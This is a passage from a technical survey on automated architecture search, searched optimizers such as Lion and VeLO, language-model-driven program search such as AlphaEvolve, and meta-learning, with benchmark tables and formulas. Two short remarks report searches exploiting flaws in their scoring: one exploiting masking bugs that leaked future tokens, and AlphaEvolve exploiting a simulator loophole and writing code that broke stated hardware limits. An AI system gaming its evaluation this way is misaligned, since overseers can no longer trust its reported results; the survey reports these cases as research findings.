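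The size of the space mattered less than whether a search could score its parts reliably with little compute. Puzzle's space is vastly larger than that of DARTS, but Puzzle needs only $80 \times 54 = 4{,}320$ scores to estimate the quality of every model in it, because the effects of changing separate layers roughly add up. In the DARTS space, shared weights did not give such reliable scores, and random search did nearly as well as more elaborate methods.

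Nemotron-Flash shows that a search does not need a trained parent model, though people designed all the building blocks it used. The search that found Swish started with only elementary mathematical functions and produced a formula that people had already written down.

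## Why hand-designed architectures stayed competitive

In 2021, ResNets, hand-designed in 2015, matched the accuracy of EfficientNets, whose base network came from an automated search. There are several possible explanations. Much of the searched networks' lead may have come from newer training recipes. The search spaces may have left out the best ideas, and gains on small networks may have vanished in larger ones. Engineers may also have tuned their training recipes, software and chips to existing designs. People also kept inventing new designs while the searches ran.

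The training recipe best explains why hand-designed image networks stayed competitive, because its measured effect is larger than the differences between good architectures. It explains less in language modelling, where the decisive step was the transformer, an architecture outside the popular search spaces.

### Old networks with new recipes

In *ResNet strikes back* (2021), Wightman, Touvron and Jégou kept the 50-layer ResNet architecture unchanged and tuned only its training. Their longest recipe runs for 600 epochs, distorts images with RandAugment and blends pairs of images. It raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 80.4%. They then trained other networks with the same recipe and measured their speed on one V100 GPU.

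| Network | Earlier accuracy | With the new recipe | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 80.4% | 2,537 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 82.0% | 1,094 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.1% | 77.0% | 3,702 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 80.1% | 80.4% | 1,787 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 82.9% | 81.6% | 561 |

The recipe added about four points to each ResNet and almost nothing to the EfficientNets, which already had a modern recipe. With it, ResNet-50 ties EfficientNet-B2 and processes 42% more images per second. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the larger EfficientNets, because the recipe was tuned for ResNet-50. With its original recipe, EfficientNet-B4 still beats both ResNets, but runs at about half the speed of ResNet-152.

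Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting ResNets*, did the same for larger networks. Better training raised a 200-layer ResNet's accuracy from 79.0% to 82.2%, and two small hand-made changes to the architecture added another 1.2 points. Some of the training changes helped only in combination, so someone testing them one at a time might have rejected them. Training for 350 epochs instead of 90 lowered accuracy until the team added regularization, and dropout lowered it until they reduced the penalty on large weights.

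The rescaled ResNets, called ResNet-RS, trained much faster than EfficientNets of similar accuracy, as measured by the time for a training step of 1,024 images on eight TPU v3 cores.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Operations per image | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-RS-350 | 84.0% | 69 billion | 1.1 |
| EfficientNet-B6 | 84.0% | 38 billion | 3.0 |
| ResNet-RS-420 | 84.4% | 128 billion | 2.1 |
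| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.7% | 74 billion | 6.0 |

EfficientNets need fewer operations but take longer to run because they rely on depthwise convolutions, which filter each channel separately. These convolutions do little arithmetic for the amount of data they move, so the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. EfficientNet's search limited the number of operations rather than the running time on the chip.

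Better design also helped. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) started from ResNet-50 and copied features of Swin, a transformer for images, one at a time. A new training recipe alone raised accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%. Changes to the architecture, including larger filters, wider layers and fewer activation functions, then raised it to 82.0%, compared with 81.3% for a Swin of the same size. The recipe contributed a little under half of the total gain. The resulting network, ConvNeXt, contains no attention, and every change came from earlier hand-designed networks.

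### RegNet

Radosavovic, Kosaraju and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Network Design Spaces*, used random sampling to guide human designers. They began with about $10^{18}$ ResNet-like networks, in which each of four stages had its own depth, its own width and two further settings. They trained 500 random ones for 10 epochs each, which took about as much computation as training five ResNet-50s fully. They then tried restrictions on the space, sampled again and compared the error distributions:

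$$F(e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[e_i < e]$$

$F(e)$ is the share of the $n$ sampled networks with an error below $e$. The team kept a restriction if it simplified the space without lowering this curve. Giving two other settings the same values in every stage made almost no difference. Requiring later stages to be at least as wide and as deep as earlier ones improved the results. In the best networks, width grew roughly in a straight line from block to block, so the final space, RegNet, contains only such networks, about $3 \times 10^8$ of them.

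"Designing Network Design Spaces" compared the best of 25 random RegNets at each size with an EfficientNet, training both with the same basic recipe. At 0.4 billion operations, EfficientNet had the lower error, 24.9% against 25.9%. At 8 to 10 billion, RegNet had the lower error, 20.1% against 21.5%, and ran more than four times as fast. But the larger EfficientNet had a published error of 16.7% when trained with its own longer recipe, so changing the recipe made a bigger difference (4.8 points) than changing the architecture (1.4 points).

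### What the search spaces left out

In *On Redundancy and Diversity in Cell-based Neural Architecture Search*, Wan, Ru and colleagues (2022) examined what searches in the DARTS space had found. They took the best 5% of more than 50,000 architectures, most of them from over ten search methods. For each operation, they estimated how much accuracy would change on average if they replaced it or moved one of its connections. Most operations had little effect on accuracy. When they checked this with real training runs, they had to switch off an average of six of an architecture's 16 operations before accuracy fell significantly.

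The parts that mattered were separable convolutions and a ResNet-style residual link, which appeared in 98.5% of the best architectures but only about half of random ones. Wan's team then drew random cells in which skip connections ran from both inputs to the first node and every other operation was a separable convolution. Two such cells had errors of 2.27% and 2.29% on CIFAR-10, while nine searched cells, retrained in the same way, ranged from 2.27% to 2.92%. The team found these rules by studying searched networks, so the searches did help, but hand-designed networks already used both separable convolutions and residual links.

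The DARTS space also left out self-attention, the core of the transformer:

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are three learned linear transformations of the same input, with one row per word or image patch, and $d$ is the width of $Q$ and $K$. The product $QK^\top$ multiplies one function of the input by another to give a weight for every pair of rows. A DARTS cell for images contains only convolutions, pooling and skip connections, and adds up their outputs. It has no way to multiply two functions of the input, so no search strategy could have found attention among these cells. Zoph and Le's recurrent cells could multiply values, but they received one word at a time plus a summary of the earlier ones, so they could not compare all pairs of words.

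DARTS appeared in 2018, a year after the transformer, so it was too late to discover attention for language. But a search over a wider space might have found the vision transformer before people introduced it in 2020.

*Searching for Autoregressive Neural Architectures from Fundamental Operations* describes einspaceAR, a search space that does include attention. It builds sequence models from matrix multiplications, softmax, linear layers and other basic operations. A model learning to predict the next token must not see later tokens, so the software tracks which values contain future information and masks them. Early versions had bugs that let some future information through, which the researchers noticed because the evolutionary search exploited them every time.

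Each search evaluated 1,000 candidates, usually after training them for about a quarter of the full schedule. The baselines were a GPT-2-style transformer and Mamba, a recurrent design. On the two text datasets, the transformers had 11 million and 19 million parameters, and the searched networks had to be smaller than the transformers. The table gives perplexities.

| Dataset | GPT-2 style | Mamba | Search from scratch | Search starting from GPT-2 |
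|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyShakespeare | 6.14 | 5.89 | 6.11 | 5.66 |
| BabiStories | 9.00 | 9.95 | 18.36 | 9.12 |

All the networks the search found used some form of attention. This is weak evidence that the search would have discovered attention on its own, since matrix products and short convolutions were the only ways to pass information between tokens, and the researchers knew which operations transformers need when they wrote the grammar. A search cannot find the transformer in a space without attention, but making attention available was not enough to match the transformer's performance. Even on simple children's stories, the networks found from scratch had twice its perplexity.

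### The Evolved Transformer, Primer and scale

A search on small models is useful only if its gains carry over to larger models and other tasks. Google found the Evolved Transformer with a search that started from the original transformer. In Google's own measurements, it matched the original on translation while using less energy.

Narang, Fedus and colleagues, most of them also at Google, tested it along with dozens of other modifications in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They used a different codebase and nearly always kept the same hyperparameters. Most of the models had about 220 million parameters. In the table, higher scores are better, except for the loss.

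| Model | Steps per second | Pretraining loss | SuperGLUE (understanding) | XSum (summaries) | WebQuestions (facts) | English–German BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline transformer | 3.50 | 1.838 | 71.7 | 17.8 | 23.0 | 26.6 |
| Evolved Transformer | 3.09 | 1.863 | 73.7 | 10.8 | 24.1 | 26.6 |
| SwiGLU activation | 3.53 | 1.789 | 76.0 | 18.2 | 24.3 | 27.0 |

Even on translation, the Evolved Transformer only tied with the baseline, and it ran 12% slower. Since 2017, the baseline had moved normalization to the start of each block and adopted a better way of encoding word positions, which may partly explain why the expected gain was missing. SwiGLU did much better. It combines a hand-designed gate with Swish, the activation function that a search had made popular.

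Most of the hand-designed modifications also transferred poorly, so the problem is not specific to automated search. Researchers had proposed many changes by hand and kept the few that worked widely. When a search produces one architecture from one small setting, that architecture goes through no such filtering until other people try to use it.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer modifications (their count of 20 includes the baseline). At 1.2 billion parameters, only two beat the baseline on a strict statistical test, and one of these failed to train at 3 billion. Seven promising modifications did train at 3 billion, and all seven beat the baseline's single run, but their ranking changed, with the best at 1.2 billion coming sixth.

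One of the seven, the squared ReLU activation $\max(0,x)^2$, came from Primer, a 2021 search for more efficient language models by some of the Evolved Transformer's creators. At the smaller size, it raised the average score on 12 tests from 48.3% to 48.8%, too little to pass the strict test. At the larger size, it raised the average from 49.9% to 50.8%.

Evaluation that uses little compute can also miss serious failures. Replacing the softmax in attention with a sigmoid raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered the average test score by 16 points. A search that ranked candidates by loss would have scored it nearly as well as the baseline. According to Zhao and colleagues, Tay and others had already found a smaller mismatch between pretraining perplexity and later performance in ten architecture families with 15 million to 40 billion parameters.

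Training length can also reverse rankings. Bello and colleagues found that widening ResNets worked better than deepening them when training lasted 10 epochs, but deepening them worked clearly better at 350 epochs.

Some choices that a search might explore hardly matter in language models. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reported that, with the number of parameters fixed, changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on loss. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. This result concerns only the shape of a transformer, not the operations inside it.

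An undated essay, *Rethink the Future of AutoML*, argues that transformers leave little room for architecture search because their layout is nearly fixed and pretraining many candidates costs too much. The cost argument is strong for searches that train every candidate from scratch, but it does not apply to methods such as Puzzle, which modify an already trained model.

### Tuning, software and chips

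A training recipe tuned for one architecture can decide a comparison with another. Wightman and colleagues developed one recipe for ResNet-50 and another for DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size, with the same number of epochs. ResNet-50 had the higher accuracy with the first recipe, by 79.9% to 79.6%, but DeiT-S won with the second, by 80.4% to 79.2%. Repeating the ResNet-50 training with 100 random seeds gave a standard deviation of 0.1 points, so the second gap is far larger than the variation between seeds.

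Software can also favour established architectures. Zhao's team could test only part of hyper-connections, a replacement for the usual skip connections, because their codebase's interface did not support the rest. The partial version did worse than the baseline, but this is weak evidence about the full method.

More tuning does not always make a new architecture competitive. Narang and colleagues tried 25 further configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Only two beat its initial result, and the best still had a loss of 2.27, compared with 2.18 for the ordinary transformer. However, the transformer itself replaced LSTMs in translation, even though engineers had spent years tuning LSTM systems and building software for them. That head start can explain why small improvements failed to catch on, but the transformer's improvement was large enough to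 overcome it.

### The NanoGPT speed record

People also kept improving the designs that searches had to beat. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, entrants train a language model to a fixed validation loss on eight H100 GPUs as fast as they can. The contest began with a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model. In April 2026, METR, which measures what AI agents can do, classified all 77 records set since May 2024. The 36 contributors had cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

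The third record introduced Muon, an optimizer that developers later used for the large language models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. For a layer's weight matrix, the averaged gradient is also a matrix, which can be written as $G = U\Sigma V^\top$. The singular values in $\Sigma$ give its size along different directions. Muon replaces $G$ with approximately $UV^\top$, so a few strong directions no longer dominate the update. Computing this exactly is slow, so Muon uses Newton–Schulz iteration, whose simplest form scales $G$ down to a matrix $X$ and repeats

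$$X \leftarrow \tfrac{3}{2}X - \tfrac{1}{2}XX^\top X.$$

Each step turns a singular value $s$ into $1.5s - 0.5s^3$. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 1.00. Muon uses a higher-degree polynomial that gets close to 1 in fewer steps.

An architecture search that holds the optimizer fixed cannot find something like Muon, however many architectures it covers. But most of the speedup came from existing ideas. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to techniques that contributors took directly from papers or libraries (including Primer's squared ReLU), 3.0 to adapted ideas and 1.6 to ideas invented for the contest. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but a third of the later records were inventions. Four records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated none of those four ideas as deep, though they looked much like other recent entries.

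The contest shows that people can improve a standard design a great deal by drawing on the whole literature. Nobody recorded the failed attempts, so the contest is not evidence that people are more efficient than a search.

### Where searched networks kept a lead

Hand-designed networks arguably spent years catching up with searched ones. The searched networks NASNet, AmoebaNet and EfficientNet led or shared the lead on ImageNet between 2017 and 2019. In the 2022 ConvNeXt paper's own comparison, a searched network, EfficientNetV2-L, was still the most accurate of those trained only on the standard version of ImageNet. It reached 85.7% at 84 images per second, while the largest ConvNeXt in that comparison reached 85.5% at 50. When both architectures were pretrained on a larger set of 14 million images, a smaller ConvNeXt matched EfficientNetV2-L at 86.8% and ran slightly faster, at 96 images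 per second.

The case for search is stronger when speed or memory is fixed in advance, as it was for MobileNetV3, Nemotron-Flash and DASH, although Nemotron-Flash and DASH beat their closest rivals by only small margins. All three searches arranged layer types that people had invented, so they could outperform rivals at a given speed without finding a successor to the transformer.

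## Searching for learning algorithms

Some searches change the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, rather than the network's architecture. Such a rule can also use information from earlier steps. AdamW, the hand-designed rule that most developers use for language models, divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, so weights with large and small gradients move at similar speeds. It also applies weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

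A better learning rule could speed up the training of almost any network, but researchers can score a candidate only by training networks with it.

### Genetic programming

John Koza's 1992 book *Genetic Programming* popularized a way of evolving programs written as trees, with operations at the branching points and inputs or constants at the ends. For example, the gradient descent rule $w - \eta g$, where $g$ is the gradient, is a tree with a minus sign at the top, $w$ on one side, and the product of $\eta$ and $g$ on the other.

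The search starts with random trees, runs each one on test problems and gives it a fitness score. Trees with better scores become parents more often. Crossover replaces a random branch of one parent with a random branch of another. For example, if the first parent is $w - \eta g$ and the second contains $g/\sqrt{v}$, where $v$ is a running average of squared gradients, replacing $g$ with that branch gives $w - \eta g/\sqrt{v}$, which is close to Adam. Mutation replaces a branch with a new random one.

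Evolved programs tend to fill up with useless code, such as the $m - m$ in $g + (m - m)$. A common explanation is that most changes damage a working program but changes inside useless code do no harm, so programs with a lot of useless code have more offspring that still work. The extra code slows down evaluation and makes the programs hard to read.

### AutoML-Zero

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to evolve whole learning algorithms, including the model, from high-school mathematics. Each program has three functions, which are lists of instructions such as multiplying a vector by a number and storing the result. Setup runs once and can set starting values. Predict receives an example's features and outputs a prediction. Learn then receives the right answer and can change anything in memory. Predict and Learn alternate during training, one example at a time, and only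 Predict runs on the validation data. The 65 available operations include no derivatives and no machine learning concepts.

Almost all programs in this space are useless. Real's team first tested linear regression, allowing only the necessary operations and fixing the programs' length to that of a known solution, yet only one random program in $10^7$ did better than a hand-written reference. Evolution found such programs five times as often, and its advantage grew on harder tasks, where good programs could be as rare as one in $10^{12}$. In the DARTS space, by contrast, nearly every random network was good, so search could add little.

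The team used regularized evolution, starting from empty programs. The tasks were so small that one processor core could evaluate 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second. To avoid repeated work, the system recorded each program's first few predictions and reused the earlier score when a new program made the same predictions.

In one experiment, random two-layer networks generated the data. When there was only one such task, evolution wrote the right weights directly into the program. With 100 tasks, each needing different weights, it produced a program that learned them. The program's prediction is $\hat{y} = u \cdot \max(0, Mx)$, and its updates are

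$$M \leftarrow M + \delta\,(u \odot a)\,x^\top, \qquad u \leftarrow u + \delta\, a, \qquad \delta = \eta\,(y - \hat{y}).$$

Here $a$ has a 1 for each active hidden unit and a 0 for the others, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The update to the first layer, $M$, is exactly what backpropagation gives for squared error. The update to the second layer, $u$, is an approximation because it uses $a$ in place of the hidden units' outputs. The researchers had again limited the operations, this time to those that two-layer networks use.

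They lifted these limits for a larger search on 10,000 processes, in which the programs had to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart. The best program reached 84.1% accuracy on full-size images, compared with 82.2% for a two-layer network tuned with the same total computation. The best program used versions of three techniques that people had already invented: adding noise to its inputs, rescaling each gradient to length 1, and making its final predictions with the sum of the weights from all training steps.

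Some tricks appeared mainly when they were useful. With only 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs evolved noise inside the network, which helps prevent overfitting, while none of the 30 runs with 800 examples did. When training was short, all 30 runs evolved a falling learning rate, compared with 3 of 30 when training was longer.

The search found only small models of this kind. The instructions could not express convolutions, and without loops, evolution would have had to discover each layer of a deeper network separately. The evolved code was also so tangled that the researchers had to work out by hand which constants they could tune on a new task.

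### Lion

Researchers searching only for an optimizer can take the network and its gradients as given. *Neural Optimizer Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2017), from Google, used a controller like Zoph and Le's to assemble update rules from a short list of parts. The rules it found included PowerSign and AddSign. PowerSign multiplies the gradient by $e$ (about 2.7) when the gradient has the same sign as its running average, and divides it by $e$ otherwise. AddSign doubles the gradient when the signs match and sets it to zero otherwise.

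In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched a much larger space, using programs built from 45 mathematical functions. They started regularized evolution from AdamW instead of empty programs because good programs were again very rare. The best of two million random programs was clearly worse than AdamW. Evolution beat both random search and a search that changed only AdamW's constants, although each of these used four times as much computation.

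Each candidate trained a small model for up to 20 minutes on one TPU. About 89% of new programs were equivalent to earlier ones, so the system could skip them. The search took about 3,000 TPU-days. In many runs, scores on the small tasks kept rising after performance on a task 500 times larger had begun to fall. The team therefore tested promising programs on tasks 10 and then 100 times larger, and kept only those that still beat the baseline.

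By the end of a search, about 70% of the statements in a program had no effect. Software removed these, but the winning program still needed editing by hand. It limited the size of the gradient and took its arcsine, and the team deleted both steps because results did not get worse without them. It divided a number by the square root of its own square, which leaves only the number's sign. Two averaging steps, with constants of about 0.9 and 1.1, combined into a single running average with a constant of about 0.99. The result was Lion:

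$$u = \text{sign}\big(0.9\,m + 0.1\,g\big), \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(u + \lambda w), \qquad m \leftarrow 0.99\,m + 0.01\,g$$

Here $m$ is the running average of the gradient and $\lambda$ sets the weight decay. Suppose a weight has $m = 0.5$ and a new gradient of −2. Then $0.9 \times 0.5 - 0.1 \times 2 = 0.25$ is positive, so the weight falls by $\eta$, apart from weight decay. A gradient of −6 would make the sum −0.15, and the weight would rise by $\eta$. Every weight moves by the same amount, so Lion needs a smaller learning rate than AdamW. Lion also uses less memory, because it stores one running average per weight while AdamW stores two.

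The table gives ImageNet accuracy for two sizes of vision transformer, with the learning rate and weight decay tuned for each optimizer.

| Optimizer | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 78.9% | 80.1% |
| PowerSign | 77.4% | 79.0% |
| AddSign | 77.4% | 78.5% |
| Lion with 0.99 in both places | 78.2% | 79.9% |
| Lion | 79.5% | 80.8% |

Earlier hand-designed optimizers also used the sign of the running average. The fourth row is close to those optimizers, so the gain over AdamW depended on the second constant, which the search had found.

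Chen and colleagues reported that Lion needed as little as a fifth of the computation AdamW used to pretrain image models, and as little as half for language models of up to 731 million parameters. But in their largest language experiments, with up to 7.5 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, Lion's perplexity was no better than Adafactor's. Adafactor is a memory-saving optimizer related to Adam.

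Later tests by other groups were less favourable. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned AdamW and ten alternatives separately at several model sizes. Lion was sometimes slightly faster than AdamW and at most 5% slower, but it fell further behind as models grew. Much of newer optimizers' apparent advantage came from comparisons with poorly tuned baselines. For a 100-million-parameter model, changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast. Using the same settings for different optimizers also makes comparisons unfair, since the best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW.

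Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi trained 2,900 models for *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025). On models with 124 million parameters, Lion did poorly with small batches but could beat AdamW with large batches or a longer warm-up, the initial phase in which the learning rate rises. On models with 720 million parameters, it did worse than AdamW even with batches of a million tokens.

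### Optimizers that are neural networks

Unlike Lion, whose rule fits in three short formulas, a learned optimizer uses a neural network that receives gradients and outputs changes to the weights. An outer loop trains this network by using it to train other networks and measuring their loss. Andrychowicz and colleagues popularized the idea in 2016 with a small LSTM that they applied to each weight separately. The LSTM beat hand-designed optimizers on problems like those it had trained on, but failed when the network being trained used a different activation function.

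Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) addressed this problem in *VeLO* by scaling up training. For each layer of the network being trained, an LSTM generates the weights of a tiny network, which computes the change to every weight in that layer. The team used about 4,000 TPU-months to train VeLO on a huge variety of small tasks, estimating its gradients with evolution strategies.

VeLO trained models faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 test tasks, and more than four times as fast on about half of them. It had trouble on problems unlike those it had been trained on. It fell behind ordinary optimizers on models with more than about 500 million parameters and on runs approaching 200,000 steps, and it was unstable on a language model with 8 billion parameters. In one reinforcement learning test, a simulated four-legged robot trained with VeLO learned only to stand still.

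In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimizers at their default settings on four larger tasks. VeLO had the lowest training loss on only one. Its developers had said it needed no tuning, but the user has to enter the planned number of training steps, and the results depended on that number. On one task VeLO reached the target training loss in time only with the full number of steps, and on another only with 75% of the steps.

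A simpler design later scaled further with far less computation. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) trained a learned optimizer in 4.5 GPU-hours on four tasks with 8-by-8-pixel images. The optimizer then trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, a million times larger than anything it had been trained on, and did better than AdamW. However, its learned network determines less of each update than VeLO's does. The user sets the learning rate, and fixed formulas, including the Newton–Schulz step from the hand-designed optimizer Muon, rescale the network's output.

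Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, improved Celo2 by making it imitate Muon at first and by restarting many practice runs from late stages of training, where learned optimizers tend to fail. The new version beat AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon was still the best at 1.3 billion.

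### Rules for reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning algorithm also specifies what an agent should learn from its rewards. In 2020 Oh and colleagues at DeepMind discovered a rule for this on toy problems. Agents trained with the rule learned to play Atari games, but not as well as agents trained with the best hand-designed algorithms.

Their successor, DiscoRL, appeared in *Nature* in 2025. Many agents play different games while a shared network takes their recent actions, predictions and rewards as input and outputs targets. Each agent adjusts its policy and predictions towards these targets. An outer loop updates the shared network to increase the agents' reward. Some of the predictions have no predefined meaning, so the search can find what is useful to predict.

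A rule discovered on 57 Atari games beat the best hand-designed algorithms on those games. It also did well on benchmarks not used in the search, and searching on more environments produced a better rule. DiscoRL therefore generalized better than VeLO had, though it was tested only in games and simulations.

### Language models as a source of mutations

Random edits usually break a program. Chen's team found that invalid programs could overwhelm their search unless software filtered them out. A language model can change many lines at once and still produce a program that is likely to run, and it can draw on ideas from the research literature.

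FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, asked a language model for new versions of one short function and kept those that scored well. It found a larger cap set in eight dimensions than mathematicians had known, with 512 points instead of 496. (A cap set is a set of grid points with no three in a line.)

AlphaEvolve followed in 2025 and can rewrite whole files. *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes its loop. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and code that scores candidates. The system puts earlier programs and their scores into a prompt, and a language model writes a new version. The system then scores that version and stores it in a database for later prompts. As in other evolutionary searches, the database keeps a varied population as well as the best programs.

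Google reported that AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel (a low-level program) for multiplying matrices by 23% on average, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. The kernel had therefore probably taken up only about 5% of the training time. Google also reported a speedup of up to 32.5% for an attention kernel. These improvements make existing computations faster without changing how the models learn.

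Gupta's team used AlphaEvolve in chip design to write rules for which data a processor should discard from its fast memory. Starting from the best published rule, it improved simulated processor speed by 5.3% in two days on traces of Google's workloads, and by 0.9% in 18 days on an older, heavily studied benchmark. Useless code was again a problem, so the team penalized long programs. People had to check the final designs because the language models sometimes wrote code that broke the hardware limits in their instructions, and the search exploited a loophole in the simulator.

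### Which discoveries people use

According to *OptiSelect* (2026), AdamW is still the default for pretraining language models. Among optimizers found by search, Lion has come closest to general use. Google has used it to train the model that predicts clicks on search ads, and it is a standard baseline in optimizer research. Some developers of large language models have adopted a new optimizer, Muon, but it was designed by hand. Moudgil and colleagues acknowledge that learned optimizers have seen little use. AutoML-Zero's programs were too simple for practical use, although the method inspired the search that found Lion.

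Google put AlphaEvolve's kernels directly into its systems. Engineers can check a kernel by comparing its output with the old kernel's and timing both on the chips they use. A new learning rule is much harder to check. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) points out that a rule discovered on small models may not transfer to full-scale training, so developers need to test it across model sizes, and the largest tests are very expensive.

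## Meta-learning: from learning to learn to few-shot classification

Learned optimizers such as VeLO are one product of meta-learning. Researchers have also meta-learned starting weights, measures of similarity and the choice of algorithm.

### What counts as meta-learning

Let $A$ be a learning procedure that takes a task's training data and returns a trained model. Its behaviour depends on meta-parameters $\omega$, which might be a learning rate, a set of starting weights or the weights of a learned optimizer. Meta-learning looks for

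$$\omega^* = \arg\min_{\omega}\; \mathbb{E}_{T}\Big[L^{T}_{\text{test}}\big(A(D^{T}_{\text{train}};\, \omega)\big)\Big].$$

Here $T$ is a task drawn from some family, $D^T_{\text{train}}$ is its training data, and $L^T_{\text{test}}$ is the model's loss on other examples from the same task. Only the loss after learning matters, so a good $\omega$ may give a model that performs badly before it receives any data from the new task.

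In practice, researchers average over a limited number of tasks and then check the result on held-out tasks. If they train on too few tasks, the meta-parameters may fit only those. Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues call this meta-overfitting in *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (2020).

Several related methods also use more than one task or more than one loop:

| Method | Tasks | What it minimizes |
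|---|---|---|
| Multi-task learning | A fixed set, all known in advance | The combined loss on those tasks |
| Transfer learning | A source task, then a new one | The loss on the source task, then the loss on the new one |
| Hyperparameter optimization | Usually one | Validation loss after training on that task |
| Meta-learning | Many, as preparation for unseen ones | Test loss after learning, averaged over tasks |

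Pretraining a network on photographs of animals and then fine-tuning it on aircraft is transfer learning rather than meta-learning, because the pretraining does not measure how well the network will learn about aircraft. Definitions of meta-learning vary, however. Hospedales and colleagues include gradient-based tuning of hyperparameters but leave out random search and Bayesian optimization. Sebastian Thrun's older definition covers any system whose performance on a family of tasks improves with the number of tasks it has seen, which would include transfer learning. The distinction between meta-learning and transfer learning became important in 2019, when researchers began to ask whether optimizing for the loss after learning gave better results than ordinary pretraining.

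### Choosing an algorithm for a dataset

In 1976 John Rice described the algorithm-selection problem. Given a problem $x$, measurable features $f(x)$ and a set of algorithms, the aim is to find a rule $S$ that picks an algorithm from the features. One version of the problem is

$$\max_S\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,p(S(f(x)),\, x)\,\big],$$

where $p$ measures how well the chosen algorithm performs. Rice's examples included numerical integration, where the best method depends on how smooth the function is.

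StatLog, a European project of the early 1990s, applied this idea to machine learning. It ran about twenty algorithms on about twenty datasets, then looked for rules linking the results to features of the datasets, such as the number of examples and classes. METAL, a later European project, ranked algorithms for a new dataset by how they had performed on the most similar earlier ones. Researchers in this area also used "landmarks", the scores of very simple algorithms, as features. If a linear classifier does well on a dataset, other linear methods are worth trying.

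Each dataset is only one training example for the selection rule, so a few dozen datasets make a small training set. AutoML software such as Auto-sklearn still uses this approach, choosing which configurations to try first based on results from past datasets.

### Learning a learning procedure

Other researchers tried to change the learning procedure itself. Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis proposed evolving both programs and the programs that modify them, so that the search could improve its own methods.

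Around 1990, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues wrote the rule for changing a connection in a neural network as a formula with adjustable parameters. The formula used only information available at that connection. A minimal version is

$$\Delta w = \omega_1\, x y + \omega_2\, w,$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the activities of the two connected units and $w$ is the current weight. With $\omega_1 = 0.1$ and $\omega_2 = 0$, this is the classic Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between units that are active together. Every connection shares the same parameters, so an outer loop has only a few numbers to adjust, and it can do so by gradient descent on how well the rule learns several tasks.

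Thrun and Lorien Pratt collected much of the early work in their 1998 book *Learning to Learn*. Jonathan Baxter's *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn*, a chapter in the book, assumes that a learner faces an environment of related problems. In handwriting recognition, for example, each character is a separate problem, but the same pen-stroke features help with all of them. The learner can search for a bias, meaning a restriction on the solutions it considers, that suits the whole environment. Searching for a bias makes no sense with only one problem, because the best bias would be the one that already contains the answer.

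Baxter's *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, published in 2000, gives bounds on how much data this takes. Suppose a network has $W$ weights in layers that all tasks share, and each of $n$ tasks adds its own output layer with $k$ weights. Ignoring constants, logarithms and the required accuracy, the number of examples needed per task is about

$$k + \frac{W}{n}.$$

With $W = 10{,}000$ and $k = 10$, one task alone needs about 10,010 units of data, while 1,000 tasks need about 20 each because they all contribute data for learning the common layers. Guaranteeing good performance on new tasks also requires the number of tasks to grow with $W$. These are worst-case bounds, so real systems often need much less.

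In 2001 Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues trained an LSTM to act as a learning procedure. At each step, the network received a new input and the correct answer for the previous one, then predicted the answer for the new input. The function linking inputs to answers changed repeatedly during training. The researchers then froze the weights and tested the network on an unfamiliar function. Its predictions still improved as examples arrived, because it could store what it had learned in its state. GPT-3 later learned from examples in its input, also without changing its weights.

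### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem for supervised learning, which David Wolpert published in 1996, limits all such methods. Four possible inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, can be labelled in 16 ways. Suppose a learner sees the labels of three inputs and has to predict the fourth. Whatever labels it sees, exactly two of the 16 labellings fit them, and those two disagree on the fourth input. Averaged over all 16 labellings, every learner is therefore right half the time.

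The theorem also applies to a learner designed by an outer loop. If all labellings are equally likely, earlier tasks carry no information about the next one, so no learning algorithm can outperform the others on average over all possible tasks.

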